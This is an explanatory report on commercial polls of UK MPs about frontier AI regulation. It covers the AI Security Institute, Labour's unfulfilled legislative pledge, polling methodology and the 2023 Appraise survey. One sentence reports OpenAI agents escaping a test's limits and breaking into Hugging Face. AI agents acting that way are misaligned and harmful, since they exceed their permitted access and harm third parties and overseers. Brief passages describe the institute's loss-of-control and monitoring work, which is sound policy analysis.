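# Surveys of UK Members of Parliament on Frontier AI Risk and Regulation

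## Members of Parliament, frontier AI and the promised law

Surveys of UK members of Parliament (MPs) on artificial intelligence are commercial opinion polls. A polling company puts a client's questions to a sample of the House of Commons, usually about 100 of its 650 members, and reports the answers without names. Since 2023, some questions have been about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Some clients want a law that would place binding duties on the companies building those systems. Pollsters have asked MPs about a one-sentence warning of human extinction that leading AI scientists signed in 2023, and about the AI Security Institute, a government testing body. They have also asked about the Labour Party's promise of legislation, which it made before winning the 2024 general election and had not kept by December 2026.

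Every MP represents one constituency. Most ministers are MPs, but they also run government departments and by convention must back government policy in public or resign. Kanishka Narayan, for example, is both the MP for Vale of Glamorgan and the minister for AI. Backbenchers are MPs who are neither ministers nor frontbench spokespeople for an opposition party. They have more freedom, though party managers press them to vote with the party. The unelected members of the House of Lords (peers) can amend and delay bills but rarely stop one that the Commons insists on. Select committees are small cross-party groups that question ministers and publish recommendations, which the government may reject. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report on AI safety, came from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, whose eleven members were seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives and two Liberal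 Democrats.

Under Commons rules, government business comes first at most sittings, so a bill that ministers dislike seldom gets enough time, however many MPs favour it. Backbenchers with their own bills compete for a few Fridays a year. Backbench opinion still matters because ministers need backbenchers' votes to pass everything else they want. The Institute for Government, a think tank, counted relations with backbenchers among the obstacles to the 2026 legislative programme. Polling MPs is worthwhile because a minister who learns that most of the governing party's backbenchers want a bill knows that it would probably pass and that refusing it may lose the government some goodwill.

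### The extinction statement of 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The signatories named in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Executives from Microsoft also signed, but Meta's leaders did not. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed on the day of release. The list in the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* also includes Bill Gates and the US congressman Ted Lieu.

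The Center deliberately kept the text short so that people who found it hard to voice worries about the most severe risks could do so together. But the brevity makes the sentence awkward as a survey question, because it contains no probability, date or policy. An MP who thinks extinction very unlikely could still agree with it because they believe even a small chance deserves attention. An MP could also agree without wanting any new law.

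When the statement came out, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was already paying attention to AI risk. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy from the nonprofit Centre for the Governance of AI, records that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all met him that same month. They discussed the severity of existential risk and argued that the UK could lead an international summit on governing AI. In June Sunak announced a summit, which was held at Bletchley Park in November.

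### The AI Security Institute

The institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, to which Sunak's government gave £100 million in 2023. The taskforce was meant to secure British capability in foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run, and to encourage their adoption. Within months, according to Ritchie and colleagues, the government had shifted its focus to safety under a new head, Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur who had written against the race to build human-level AI. At the Bletchley summit the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind in the world. Its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances.

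The institute's staff test advanced models, often before release, for dangerous abilities such as helping with cyber-attacks or with chemical and biological weapons. They also work on loss of control, where people can no longer oversee or stop an AI system. The House of Lords Library describes two teams working on this problem. A control team designs and tests safeguards, such as having one AI system flag another's suspicious behaviour for a person to check. An alignment team funds research into making systems pursue what people intend. Ministers report the test results to Parliament. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told the Commons in September that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete in the institute's tests had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the most recent models had mostly beaten that trend.

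On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary in the Labour government, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications: weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. It gained a criminal misuse team, shared with the Home Office, though Kyle also insisted that its work would not change. Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that dangers might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, so loss of control stayed within the remit. Ritchie and colleagues suspect that there may also have been a diplomatic motive. Donald Trump had just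 returned to office in the United States, and "AI safety" had become a toxic phrase among some American conservatives. Kyle's letter contains no hint of this motive.

Parliament could make the institute a statutory body, giving it a legal footing that ministers could not remove by themselves. It could separately give the institute statutory powers, such as the power to demand access to a model before release. According to the House of Lords Library, the government said in January 2025 that it intended to make the institute a statutory body. When an MP asked about statutory powers that July, Clark (2025), a technology minister, restated the general policy on AI regulation in her written answer, *AI Security Institute*, without answering yes or no.

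The institute still had no such powers at the start of December 2026. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) pointed out in mid-November that it cannot compel a company to share a model and depends on developers' goodwill. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of statutory powers over model access as a gap the same week. Voluntary cooperation has worked fairly well so far. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. Andy Burnham, prime minister since July 2026, relies on its judgement. On 30 November he quoted a letter from the institute to a parliamentary committee, as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute's scientists believed, while "highly uncertain",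 that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them.

### From white paper to manifesto promise

The British government initially held that AI needed no law of its own. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Sunak's ministers published the white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. They proposed to regulate "the use of AI rather than the technology itself" and to leave this to existing regulators, who would apply a common set of non-statutory principles. Ministers conceded that foundation models might need further thought but concluded, in a passage Ritchie and colleagues quote, that it "would be premature to take specific regulatory action" on them because doing so might stifle innovation and slow adoption.

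Over the following year the Conservatives moved some way from this. In a speech shortly before the Bletchley summit, Sunak said that companies should not be left "marking their own homework", but that the UK would not "rush to regulate". He asked how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. In February 2024 his government went further. Ritchie and colleagues quote its prediction that every country would "in time, want to place targeted mandatory interventions" governing how companies build and release highly capable general-purpose systems. The government set no date for introducing such interventions in Britain.

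Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman in opposition, responded to the Bletchley summit by calling for binding requirements on companies developing powerful AI. Labour's manifesto of June 2024, as quoted by Computer Weekly, pledged to "ensure the safe development and use of AI models" by "introducing binding regulation on ..." and by banning the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes. The Conservatives had offered nothing binding. Labour did not define "most powerful", list the companies' duties or give a date. *What will the next UK government do about regulating and supporting AI?*, a briefing by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the fullest account of Labour's plans. According to the briefing, Labour would turn the big technology companies' voluntary safety commitments into legal ones and require frontier developers to release their safety data.

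Labour won the election, and on 17 July 2024 the promise reappeared in weaker form in the King's Speech, which the government writes for the monarch to set out its priorities for the coming session of Parliament. The UK government's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024) commits ministers to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" and gives its purpose as "to place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models". "Requirements" replaced "binding regulation", and a commitment to "seek to" legislate did not guarantee that ministers would succeed. The official text names a bill in brackets after most of its legislative pledges, including the Employment Rights Bill in the sentence just before, but names none after the pledge on AI. Reuters' *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024) also reported that day that the government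 had stopped short of proposing any specific law. The omission did not rule out a bill, since a government can introduce bills that were not in the speech, as the Institute for Government's *What was in the 2024 King’s Speech?* explains.

The promised bill did not appear. According to the House of Lords Library, ministers were still refining their proposals in March 2025 and promised a public consultation, and by June the Guardian was reporting that they had dropped a short bill in favour of a broader one in the next session. In December 2025 Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, said she was thinking about particular areas where the government might need to act, "rather than a big all-encompassing bill". The next King's Speech, in May 2026, contained no AI bill, and both the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) and IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* called the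 absence conspicuous. The speech did include plans for "sandboxes", controlled settings in which businesses can try out new products, including AI.

### The case for regulating use

Ministers of both parties have preferred existing regulators, and their oldest reason is that the danger of an AI system depends heavily on how people use it. The same model can draft a birthday message or screen job applicants, and the people who understand discrimination in hiring, or safety in hospitals, already work for the bodies that oversee those fields. Clark made this argument in the July 2025 answer, saying that most AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use", where expert regulators are best placed to act.

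Narayan gave a longer defence in February 2026, in evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which is made up of MPs and peers. The transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), is uncorrected, meaning that neither he nor the members had had a chance to amend it. He argued that AI developers already answer to data protection and equality law, and that their liability is the same whether a product uses AI or an older statistical method. If existing law misses a specific harm, he said, Parliament can close the gap quickly. His example was chatbots that fell outside the Online Safety Act, the law on harmful internet content, and the government was seeking new powers to deal with them. He added that fixed rules may not suit a fast-changing technology. In the arrangement he defended, the AI Security Institute examines models before release and regulators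 enforce the law afterwards.

Ministers also make an economic argument, though more quietly. Frontier developers can invest elsewhere, and Labour came to office with growth as its first mission. Ritchie and colleagues think fear of losing investment, especially American investment, may explain why the promised bill did not appear. Kyle said while in office that he was dealing with companies that outspent the entire British state on innovation, and that this called for humility and statecraft.

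Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the human rights committee, asked Narayan which regulators could block an AI system over risks found during its development. He named the conditions that data law places on automated decisions, and said that in most other areas regulators check compliance after release. Ritchie and colleagues, who favour a new regulator for the most advanced AI, argue that this leaves out developers, who are best able to act. A developer can change the training data or teach a model to refuse harmful requests, but a hospital or bank that buys the product cannot. Ritchie and colleagues add that other industries, such as medicine, are regulated at several stages. A drug company must show that a medicine is safe, and a doctor must still prescribe it properly. Opponents of frontier regulation reply that it would concentrate power in a few firms and spend effort on speculative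 dangers. Nobody has found an easy way to define which models count as frontier models.

Much of the disagreement is about whether serious harm can occur before anyone uses a product. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped the limits of a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. In a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough after that. It is hard to say which sector's regulator would have been responsible for a test inside a company, and this seems to us the strongest evidence against relying on point-of-use rules alone.

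The government's case was not quite an argument against the manifesto promise, though, because Clark wrote of "most" AI systems and the promise concerned only a handful of developers. In October 2026, Narayan said in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". The government proposed to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect essential services, such as hospitals and utilities, from AI-related risks, including loss of control.

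## How a survey of MPs is carried out and how precise it is

Several British polling companies charge list prices to put clients' questions to MPs. YouGov charges £975 for a standard question on its *UK MPs Omnibus* and £1,050 for an open-ended one. It surveys 100 MPs and delivers results four weeks after fieldwork starts. A campaign group can therefore ask five standard questions for £4,875. An omnibus is a shared questionnaire on which several clients buy space, so a question about AI may appear between others on housing and defence. Savanta's *MPs Panel* works in much the same way and reaches 100 MPs in every month that Parliament sits.

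### From questionnaire to tables

The client and the pollster first agree the questions. A 2017 YouGov rate card offered free help with drafting and allowed up to ten answer options. When YouGov interviewed MPs for the launch of its service, they complained that existing questionnaires often misrepresented their views or gave them no chance to qualify an answer, according to Research Live's *YouGovStone to survey MPs*. An MP who wants only a narrow law on AI may have that problem with a question offering "support" and "oppose".

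The pollster then invites MPs to take part. Neither YouGov nor Savanta explains on its product page how it recruits MPs or whether it pays them. Some MPs have declared small fees from polling companies in the Commons register of financial interests, and some of them reported that the money went to charity.

MPs usually answer online. YouGov planned ten survey rounds for 2017, each lasting ten to twelve days and all at times when the House was sitting. Other surveys have taken longer. Savanta took from 5 September to 8 October 2025 to reach 100 MPs for *Deliberative Democracy Polling* (2026), a project for the charity Carnegie UK.

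As answers come in, the pollster tries to fill quotas, or target numbers, for each party and often for each region, but the sample never matches them perfectly. *What Do British Politicians Think?*, by the political scientists Pearson and Jeffery, uses a survey of 103 MPs that Survation conducted in late 2024. The sample included 72 Labour MPs, 16 Conservatives and six Liberal Democrats. Liberal Democrats held about 11% of the seats in the Commons but made up 6% of the sample.

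Weighting corrects such gaps by counting some answers more than others. YouGov's *Civic Future MP polling* (January 2025) had 108 respondents. Weighting counted the six Liberal Democrats as twelve people and the 77 Labour MPs as 68. Pollsters weight by different traits in different surveys. For Carnegie UK, Savanta used party, region, age, length of service and marginality (how narrowly the MP had won the seat). For a survey of 102 MPs in early 2024, it used gender but not marginality.

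Finally, the pollster gives the client tables that break the answers down by party, region and other groups, without names. YouGov's rate card also offered separate figures for members of particular select committees. Anonymity is weaker in such small groups. If a group has only two respondents and they give the same answer, anyone who knows who took part can tell what each of them said.

### What a pollster must publish

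Most well-known polling companies belong to the British Polling Council, an industry body founded in 2004. Its *Overview Of The Rules Of Disclosure* requires every published report of a member company's survey to give the client, the interview dates, the method, the population the sample represents, the sample size and coverage, and the percentages behind any conclusion. The report should also include the full question wording and a link to the tables "whenever it is practical".

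Within two working days of first releasing results, the pollster must put the full tables on its website or make them available on request. The tables must show the exact questions in the order MPs saw them, all the answer options, and the number of respondents before and after weighting. By the same deadline, the pollster must also describe how it drew and weighted the sample.

The deadline runs from publication, so a client can hold results for as long as it likes. Savanta published the Carnegie UK figures on 22 April 2026, more than six months after the last MP had answered. A client may also keep a private survey secret permanently. But if it publishes some of the answers, the pollster must release any others that bear on the same topic or cast doubt on the published ones. This is the most important rule for campaign surveys because it limits how selectively a client can publish helpful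 answers.

The British Polling Council does not judge whether a question was fair. Its *Making A Complaint* refers complaints about wording or sampling to other professional bodies, and forbids members to present membership as a mark of quality. A loaded survey can therefore comply fully with the Council's rules. Prospect's *A good death* describes a public poll by the company Focaldata, commissioned by Care Not Killing, a group opposed to assisted dying. Respondents first read ten reasons why assisted dying was a bad idea. In an article written just before a debate on the subject, the former prime minister Gordon Brown quoted the poll's result that 70% wanted to put social and end-of-life care first. The disclosure rules let readers find out about the ten reasons, but only if they look for that information.

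### The margin of error for 108 MPs

YouGov questioned 108 MPs about AI in May 2023 for Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), and that sample size will serve for a worked example. If the 108 had been drawn at random, the usual 95% margin of error would be

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of people asked. At p = 50% and n = 108 this comes to 9.4 percentage points. In 95 out of 100 such samples, the survey figure would fall within that distance of the true one.

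This version of the formula treats the population as unlimited, which is accurate enough for a poll of the British public. But the Commons has only 650 members, and the 108 surveyed are a sixth of them. The pollster already has their answers, so chance affects only the estimate for the other members. The finite population correction accounts for this by multiplying the margin by √((650 − 108)/(650 − 1)), or 0.914, which reduces it to 8.6 points.

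A margin of error of 8.6 points is equivalent to 56 MPs. If a survey finds that 50% of MPs hold a view, the actual number could be anywhere from about 270 to about 380. The survey has to show about 59% agreement before a reader can be reasonably sure that more than half the House agrees. Comparisons over time are less precise because both surveys have sampling error. Between a sample of 108 and another of 100, a change of less than about 12 points may be due to chance.

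Small percentages have smaller margins of error in points, but larger ones relative to their size. A result of 6%, which is six or seven of the 108 MPs surveyed, has a corrected margin of 4.1 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 2% to 10%. A symmetrical margin is less accurate this close to zero than the Wilson interval, which gives a range of about 3% to 11.5%, or between 20 and 75 of all MPs.

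Party figures rest on far fewer answers. The margins below apply the same formula, with the correction, to the Civic Future sample.

| Group | MPs who answered | Approximate number in the Commons | Margin at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All MPs | 108 | 650 | ±8.6 points |
| Labour | 77 | 400 | ±10 points |
| Conservative | 20 | 120 | ±20 points |
| Liberal Democrat | 6 | 72 | ±39 points |

Chance could plausibly explain a gap of up to roughly 22 points between Labour and Conservative MPs. The Liberal Democrat row is included mainly as a warning about small samples, since one MP changing their answer would move the party's unweighted figure by 17 points.

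Weighting also affects precision, because when six people are counted as twelve, anything unusual about their answers counts double. By a standard approximation, party weighting alone left the 108 Civic Future answers about as precise as 100 equally weighted ones, which would raise the margin of error from 8.6 points to about 9. On questions where MPs divide along party lines, correcting the party mix recovers some of the lost precision.

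### What the margin leaves out

The MPs who answered were not a random sample, although all of these figures are calculated as if they were. *The Sample*, a description of YouGov's panel of the general public, says that the company uses quota sampling "as opposed to random probability sampling". An MP panel consists of members who were willing to take part, with more added until the quotas are full, so the margin of error is best read as a minimum.

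How much worse the real error is depends on why the other 540 or so MPs did not answer, and pollsters publish little about that. Savanta's method notes give the number of MPs interviewed but not the number invited. Surveys of other politicians suggest that non-response could skew the results. Pearson and Jeffery emailed every local councillor in the UK and got 1,757 replies, a response rate of about 9%. Conservatives made up 26% of councillors but 19% of those who replied. Weighting by party can correct that imbalance, but weighting only corrects for traits that the pollster knows and uses.

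The weights do not account for MPs' interest in the subject. If MPs who worry about AI are more likely to fill in a survey about it, the results will exaggerate the worry, and weighting by region or age will not correct this. An omnibus survey offers some protection because MPs open it without choosing a topic, unlike a survey devoted to AI that names the subject in its invitation.

It is also unclear how often staff answer surveys for MPs. MPs' offices receive far more email than a member can read, and researchers deal with much of it. An assistant who knows the MP's position on hospitals or tax may complete a survey on those subjects quite accurately. On frontier AI, where many MPs have no settled position, the assistant may be giving their own opinion. YouGov described its online results in 2017 as "certified", but did not explain in the rate card what it had certified or how.

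Ministers may also be missing from the sample, because they have less time and more to lose if an answer leaks. None of the weighting schemes described above includes ministerial office, so a sample could match the House on party, region and age while containing almost no ministers. Their absence would tend to inflate support for binding AI regulation, since ministers are the MPs most committed to the official line. It matters less if the reader wants to know how much pressure ministers face from their own backbenchers.

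Even a truthful answer from the right person may not predict what that person will do. An MP can tick "support" in an anonymous survey without using parliamentary time, offending party managers or choosing between bills. Anonymity does let a governing-party MP disagree with ministers safely, so the survey may capture MPs' private views well but still predict their votes poorly.

Pearson and Jeffery conclude that MP surveys need to be treated with care and are less robust than large polls of the public, but give a useful indication. Two surveys on housing offer some support for their usefulness. Survation and Ipsos separately asked MPs very similar questions about new housing in their local area, and both found MPs keener on it than the public was. Agreement between companies makes it less likely that a result comes from an unusual sample, though all the panels could still share a bias.

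### Three surveys and two votes on assisted dying

A harder test of a survey is to compare it with a recorded vote in the Commons, called a division. MPs have never voted on a frontier AI bill, but they have voted repeatedly on assisted dying, and Care Not Killing had MPs surveyed before two of those votes.

The most recent survey dates from July 2026 and covered 100 backbench MPs. An early press release about it, which the Catholic news site ICN carried as *Two-thirds of MPs concerned that passing Assisted Dying Bill will undermine trust*, names no pollster, gives no weighting or exact dates and links to no tables. The headline also goes further than the statement MPs agreed with, which was that passing a law that fails to protect people would undermine trust in politics. An MP could accept that and still think this bill protected people.

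ICN's *Assisted dying vote on a knife-edge, suggests new poll*, published the day before the vote, gave the more useful result. 37% chose the answer "I support it in principle and support this Bill as it stands", and another 15% supported the principle but wanted further safeguards. The release described everyone outside the 37% as having reservations, which included everyone from people who wanted an amendment to people who opposed assisted dying altogether.

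On 11 September 2026 the Commons rejected the bill by 286 votes to 270. Ayes and Noes' *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill* (2026), an unofficial record of the division, lists 92 MPs who did not vote. The Ayes were 49% of the votes cast but 42% of the whole House. The survey's 37% is better compared with the 42%, because the survey also included MPs who would go on to abstain. With 100 respondents, the 37% has a margin of error of nearly 9 points, so the two figures are compatible. They would match exactly if about a third of the MPs who wanted more safeguards had voted for the bill anyway. Treating the remaining 63% as opponents would have been badly wrong, because only 44% of the House voted No.

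The comparison is inexact in other ways. The survey excluded ministers, who could vote, and took place before Burnham, the new prime minister, said on 29 July that fixing palliative and social care should come first. He later let it be known that he would abstain. *UK End of Life Bill falls* (Nugent, 2026) attributes the defeat to Labour MPs who did not vote. There were about twenty of them on each earlier occasion and more than fifty this time. A question about whether MPs supported the bill could not have detected that increase.

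Care Not Killing's 2025 survey matched the final vote less well, although its methods are much better documented. Whitestone Insight, a member of the British Polling Council, interviewed 103 MPs online between 6 March and 8 April 2025 and asked how they intended to vote at third reading, the bill's final Commons stage. Care Not Killing's *MPs turning against assisted dying bill finds “bombshell” poll* (2025) reported 42% against and 36% for, with 13% undecided, 5% planning to abstain and 8% preferring not to say. These figures add up to 104%, more than rounding can explain. LabourList's *Assisted dying approved at third reading* (2025) recorded that MPs passed the bill in June by 314 votes to 291.

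The opponents' six-point lead did not justify a headline, because the margin of error on a lead is wider than on a single percentage, and in a sample of this size it was about 16 points. The survey put opposition at 42%, close to the 45% of the House that voted No, but it put support at 36%, when 48% voted Aye. Probably a good number of earlier supporters told the pollster that they were undecided, or declined to say, and then voted for the bill again. An unlucky mix of MPs cannot easily explain the shortfall, because Whitestone had weighted the sample to match the previous vote on the bill, when 51% of the House supported it. Real changes of mind do not explain it either. The University of Liverpool's *Assisted dying* (2025) found that only 11 of the 56 MPs who changed their vote between the two divisions switched to Yes.

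Whitestone surveyed MPs again in spring 2026, when supporters were considering bringing the bill back. Right To Life UK's *More MPs would likely oppose assisted suicide Bill than support* reported that 41% were certain to vote Aye again and 45% would still vote No. In September the shares of the whole House were 42% and 44%. A survey of about 100 people can't be relied on to come that close, so luck must have helped. But the question was about voting and separated firm supporters from soft ones, which the July question did only indirectly.

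A panel of about 100 MPs can therefore come within its margin of error of a real vote, and a campaign group's sponsorship does not by itself make the results useless. But one match cannot validate the method, since a biased panel will sometimes come close too. Assisted dying was also unusually easy to survey. By 2026 most MPs had already voted on it in public, so they had formed a view, and Whitestone could weight its 2025 sample by an earlier division. Parties let their members decide freely, and the government said on its page *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill 2026* (2026) that it was neutral on the principle. A pollster asking about frontier AI has no past division to weight by, and on a government bill the party whips would tell MPs how to vote.

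## The 2023 YouGov survey for Appraise

YouGov surveyed 108 MPs about AI between 3 and 31 May 2023. Appraise, a network of policy and advocacy professionals, commissioned the survey and called it the first of its kind. More MPs felt optimistic about AI than pessimistic, but fewer than a quarter felt they understood what it would mean for citizens and society, and only 6% thought existing regulators had the skills to govern it. That House of Commons sat for only another year, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

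### Sponsor, sample and wording

James Boyd-Wallis and Aidan Muller launched Appraise on 6 June 2023, six days after fieldwork ended. The network states on its website that it supports "a vibrant AI sector in the UK". Boyd-Wallis also runs a public affairs firm, Highbury Communications. According to his AI Summit London speaker profile, many of his clients are developing uses for AI, such as chatbots and automated marking.

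Appraise (2023) also argued in its launch message that "a climate of fear does not lead to thoughtful policy" and that rushing to regulate could jeopardise innovation. It described warnings about AI, including the extinction statement, as "hype" and "doomsaying". Appraise was therefore not looking for evidence that MPs wanted a frontier AI bill, but a finding that MPs feel ill-informed does suit a network that offers to host the discussion.

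Appraise describes the 108 MPs as representative of the House but does not explain how YouGov weighted their answers. YouGov probably used the same method as in another survey, which it began on 5 June (YouGov, 2023). The tables for that survey show 114 respondents, including 63 Conservative and 34 Labour MPs. YouGov weighted the 27 women to count as 39 people and the 11 Midlands MPs to count as 19. If the Appraise sample had the same party mix, it contained about 60 Conservative and 32 Labour MPs. The two surveys ran one after the other for about four weeks each, so Appraise may have bought space on a regular omnibus survey, in which case MPs would not have taken part because of a special interest in AI.

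The exact questions are unpublished, and neither Appraise nor YouGov seems to have put the full tables online, so readers have to rely on paraphrases, which differ. Appraise's page says 23% of MPs "feel they understand the implications for citizens and society". Information Age's *Just 6% of MPs confident in UK regulators to monitor AI* reports that the same 23% understand the "full implications" of the technology, which is a much bigger claim for an MP to make.

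### The answers

The most complete figures are in two 2023 articles by Carter on the technology news site DIGIT, *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI* (June) and *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do* (August). An asterisk in the table marks a figure calculated by subtracting the published ones from 100%, so rounding could make it wrong by about a percentage point.

| Subject, as reported | More favourable to AI or its regulators | Less favourable | Neither, unsure or don't know |
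|---|---|---|---|
| General feeling about AI | 44% optimistic | 27% pessimistic | 29% |
| AI is developing too fast | 22% disagree | 45% agree | 33%* |
| Existing regulators have the skills to govern AI | 6% confident | 69% not confident | 25%* |
| Priority as AI is rolled out | 14% innovation and growth | 60% safety | 26%* |
| AI's impact will be fairly distributed | 9% yes | 63% no | 28%* |
| Filtering emails for spam or fraud | 57% comfortable | 17%* uncomfortable | 26% |
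| Decisions on moderating harmful content | 30% comfortable | 38% uncomfortable | 32% |
| Decisions on credit scores and insurance premiums | 31%* comfortable | 46% uncomfortable | 23% |
| Spread of AI-generated content | 10%* comfortable | 67% uncomfortable | 23% |

The only published figure on understanding AI is the 23% of MPs who agreed. The other 77% could include MPs who felt they had some grasp of the subject but not enough to agree.

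On every question in the table, between 23% and 33% of MPs did not take a side. For the uses of AI, the August article combines "neither" with "don't know", although they can mean different things. An MP who would let software remove terrorist videos but not political posts might reasonably answer "neither" on moderation, while "don't know" suggests the MP has not formed a view. The missing answers on safety and innovation are even harder to interpret, because some MPs may have wanted to give both equal priority.

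Optimists outnumbered pessimists by 17 points, slightly more than the margin of error of about 14 points for a lead in a sample this size, but they were still a minority of the MPs surveyed. Many optimists may also have thought that AI was developing too fast, since someone can expect a technology to do good and still want it to arrive more slowly. On moderation, the eight-point lead for discomfort is too small to show which view was more common in the whole House.

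MPs were most comfortable with spam filters, where a mistake usually does little harm. They were less comfortable with software that decides who pays more for insurance. Almost the same share of MPs were comfortable with moderation as with credit scoring, and the main difference between the two was how many MPs were undecided.

The 67% figure for AI-generated content needs more caution, because Appraise's own page gives "disinformation" as an example of the applications it asked about and does not mention AI-generated content. These may be two descriptions of the same question. If the wording mentioned disinformation, two-thirds of MPs were objecting to something few people would defend, and their answers are weak evidence of their views on other AI-generated content, such as advertising.

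The results in Carter's August article almost certainly came from the same fieldwork as the June findings, although the article calls the June findings "separate". Appraise's page on the May survey lists applications of AI among its subjects, and the August article repeats the figures of 44% for optimism and 27% for pessimism. Appraise may have held back the results on applications until August, or reporters may have left them out in June.

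### What the 6% can support

None of the published questions concerned human extinction, frontier models or binding duties on the companies that develop them. Appraise's summary does not list these subjects either, though only the full tables could rule them out. The Center for AI Safety released its extinction statement on 30 May, with one day of fieldwork left, so most of the MPs had probably already answered. The questions about particular applications covered how people use AI, not how companies train or test models.

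The question on regulators was the most relevant to the later debate about legislation, because the March 2023 white paper relied on those regulators. Of the MPs surveyed, 69% lacked confidence in them, so even allowing for sampling error, the House was not broadly satisfied with its regulators. Conservative MPs were barely more likely to be confident (7%) than Labour MPs (6%), even though the policy was their own government's.

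MPs who lack this confidence do not necessarily support a new law. One who thinks regulators lack expertise might want to give them more money and better-paid engineers. Another might want a specialist regulator, and a third might want the state to leave AI alone because it would regulate badly. The party figures also suggest that the question did not measure support for legislation. Labour MPs were already calling for stronger regulation, as Boyd-Wallis noted in *We can’t base artificial intelligence laws off of the risks we only imagine*, an article for City AM, so a question that measured such support would probably have divided Labour and Conservative MPs more.

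Boyd-Wallis wrote that the findings called the white paper into question and that regulators needed the right expertise. But he also urged Sunak to resist "calls for greater regulation based on assumed risks", and wanted rules to vary by industry, so that a retailer recommending clothes would face lighter rules than a healthcare provider.

Muller went further on the regulators, telling DIGIT that they "don't have the required expertise, and it seems MPs are aware of this". The survey is weak evidence that regulators lack expertise. Since 69% of the MPs surveyed had no confidence in regulators and only 23% felt they understood AI's implications, at least 46% must have doubted the regulators without claiming to understand those implications. These MPs may still have been right, perhaps because they had seen regulators struggle with other technologies. But their answers measure only their confidence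 in regulators, and assessing the regulators' competence would require looking at their staff and work.

MPs preferred safety to innovation by 60% to 14%, which is better evidence that they would accept some restraint on AI. But this result also doesn't show what they meant by "safety" or who they thought should pay for it. An MP worried about biased policing software and another worried about engineered viruses could both have chosen safety.

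### The headlines

Appraise's page opens with the 44% who were optimistic and the 23% who felt they understood AI, but the 6% figure made the headlines. Information Age, Verdict and UKTN used it in theirs on 21 June, the day after Appraise published the survey, and DIGIT did on 22 June. According to Appraise's list of coverage, AI Business followed on 27 June with "Most MPs Say UK Lacks Skills to Govern AI".

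Several reporters changed the meaning slightly. UKTN presented a question about skills as one about trust in its headline, *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds*, although an MP can trust a regulator's motives and still think it employs too few specialists. UKTN also left out the 69%, so its readers could easily have assumed that the other 94% all lacked confidence, when about a quarter of MPs had taken neither side. Verdict said the question was about expertise to tackle "the dangers of AI", a phrase missing from the other accounts.

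UKTN called the findings a blow to Sunak and wrote that Labour appeared "even more sceptical" than the Conservatives, based on a difference of one percentage point. If the sample had a typical party mix, 7% of the Conservatives would be about four MPs and 6% of the Labour group about two. One additional confident Labour MP would have reversed the order. Carter's description of the party gap as "minuscule" was more accurate.

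The articles under these headlines included quotations with the opposite emphasis. Both Information Age and UKTN printed Boyd-Wallis's complaint that there had been "a huge amount of scaremongering" since the white paper, and Information Age also reported that Google's UK managing director had called the government's approach "best in class". The headlines alone did not show that the survey's sponsor was worried about excessive fear of AI.

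### After the 2024 election

Appraise does not appear to have surveyed MPs again. Its list of publications up to February 2025 contains no second survey. Its research in 2024 consisted of conversations with nine experts on AI safety and, later, five on the wider AI debate. Boyd-Wallis presented findings on MPs' attitudes at an online event in January 2024, but the announcement, University of Bath's *What do MPs think of AI*, gives no sign of new fieldwork.

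The general election of July 2024 then replaced most of the House. Cracknell's *What do we know about the 2024 cohort of MPs* counted 335 people who had never been MPs before, or 52% of the total. Another 15 had sat in an earlier Parliament but not the last one, and the remaining 300 were re-elected. Of the 350 MPs who left, 218 lost their seats and 132 retired, according to *Candidates and MPs* (2025). The Conservatives fell from more than half of the Commons to 19%, and Labour rose to 63%.

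Survey results can change a great deal after such an election without anyone changing their mind. *New parliament considerably ‘greener’ than its predecessor, MP survey suggests* (2024) reported YouGov's finding that support for the target of net zero emissions by 2050 rose from 76% of MPs in the old House to 94% in the new one. The arrival of hundreds of Labour MPs could account for much of that increase.

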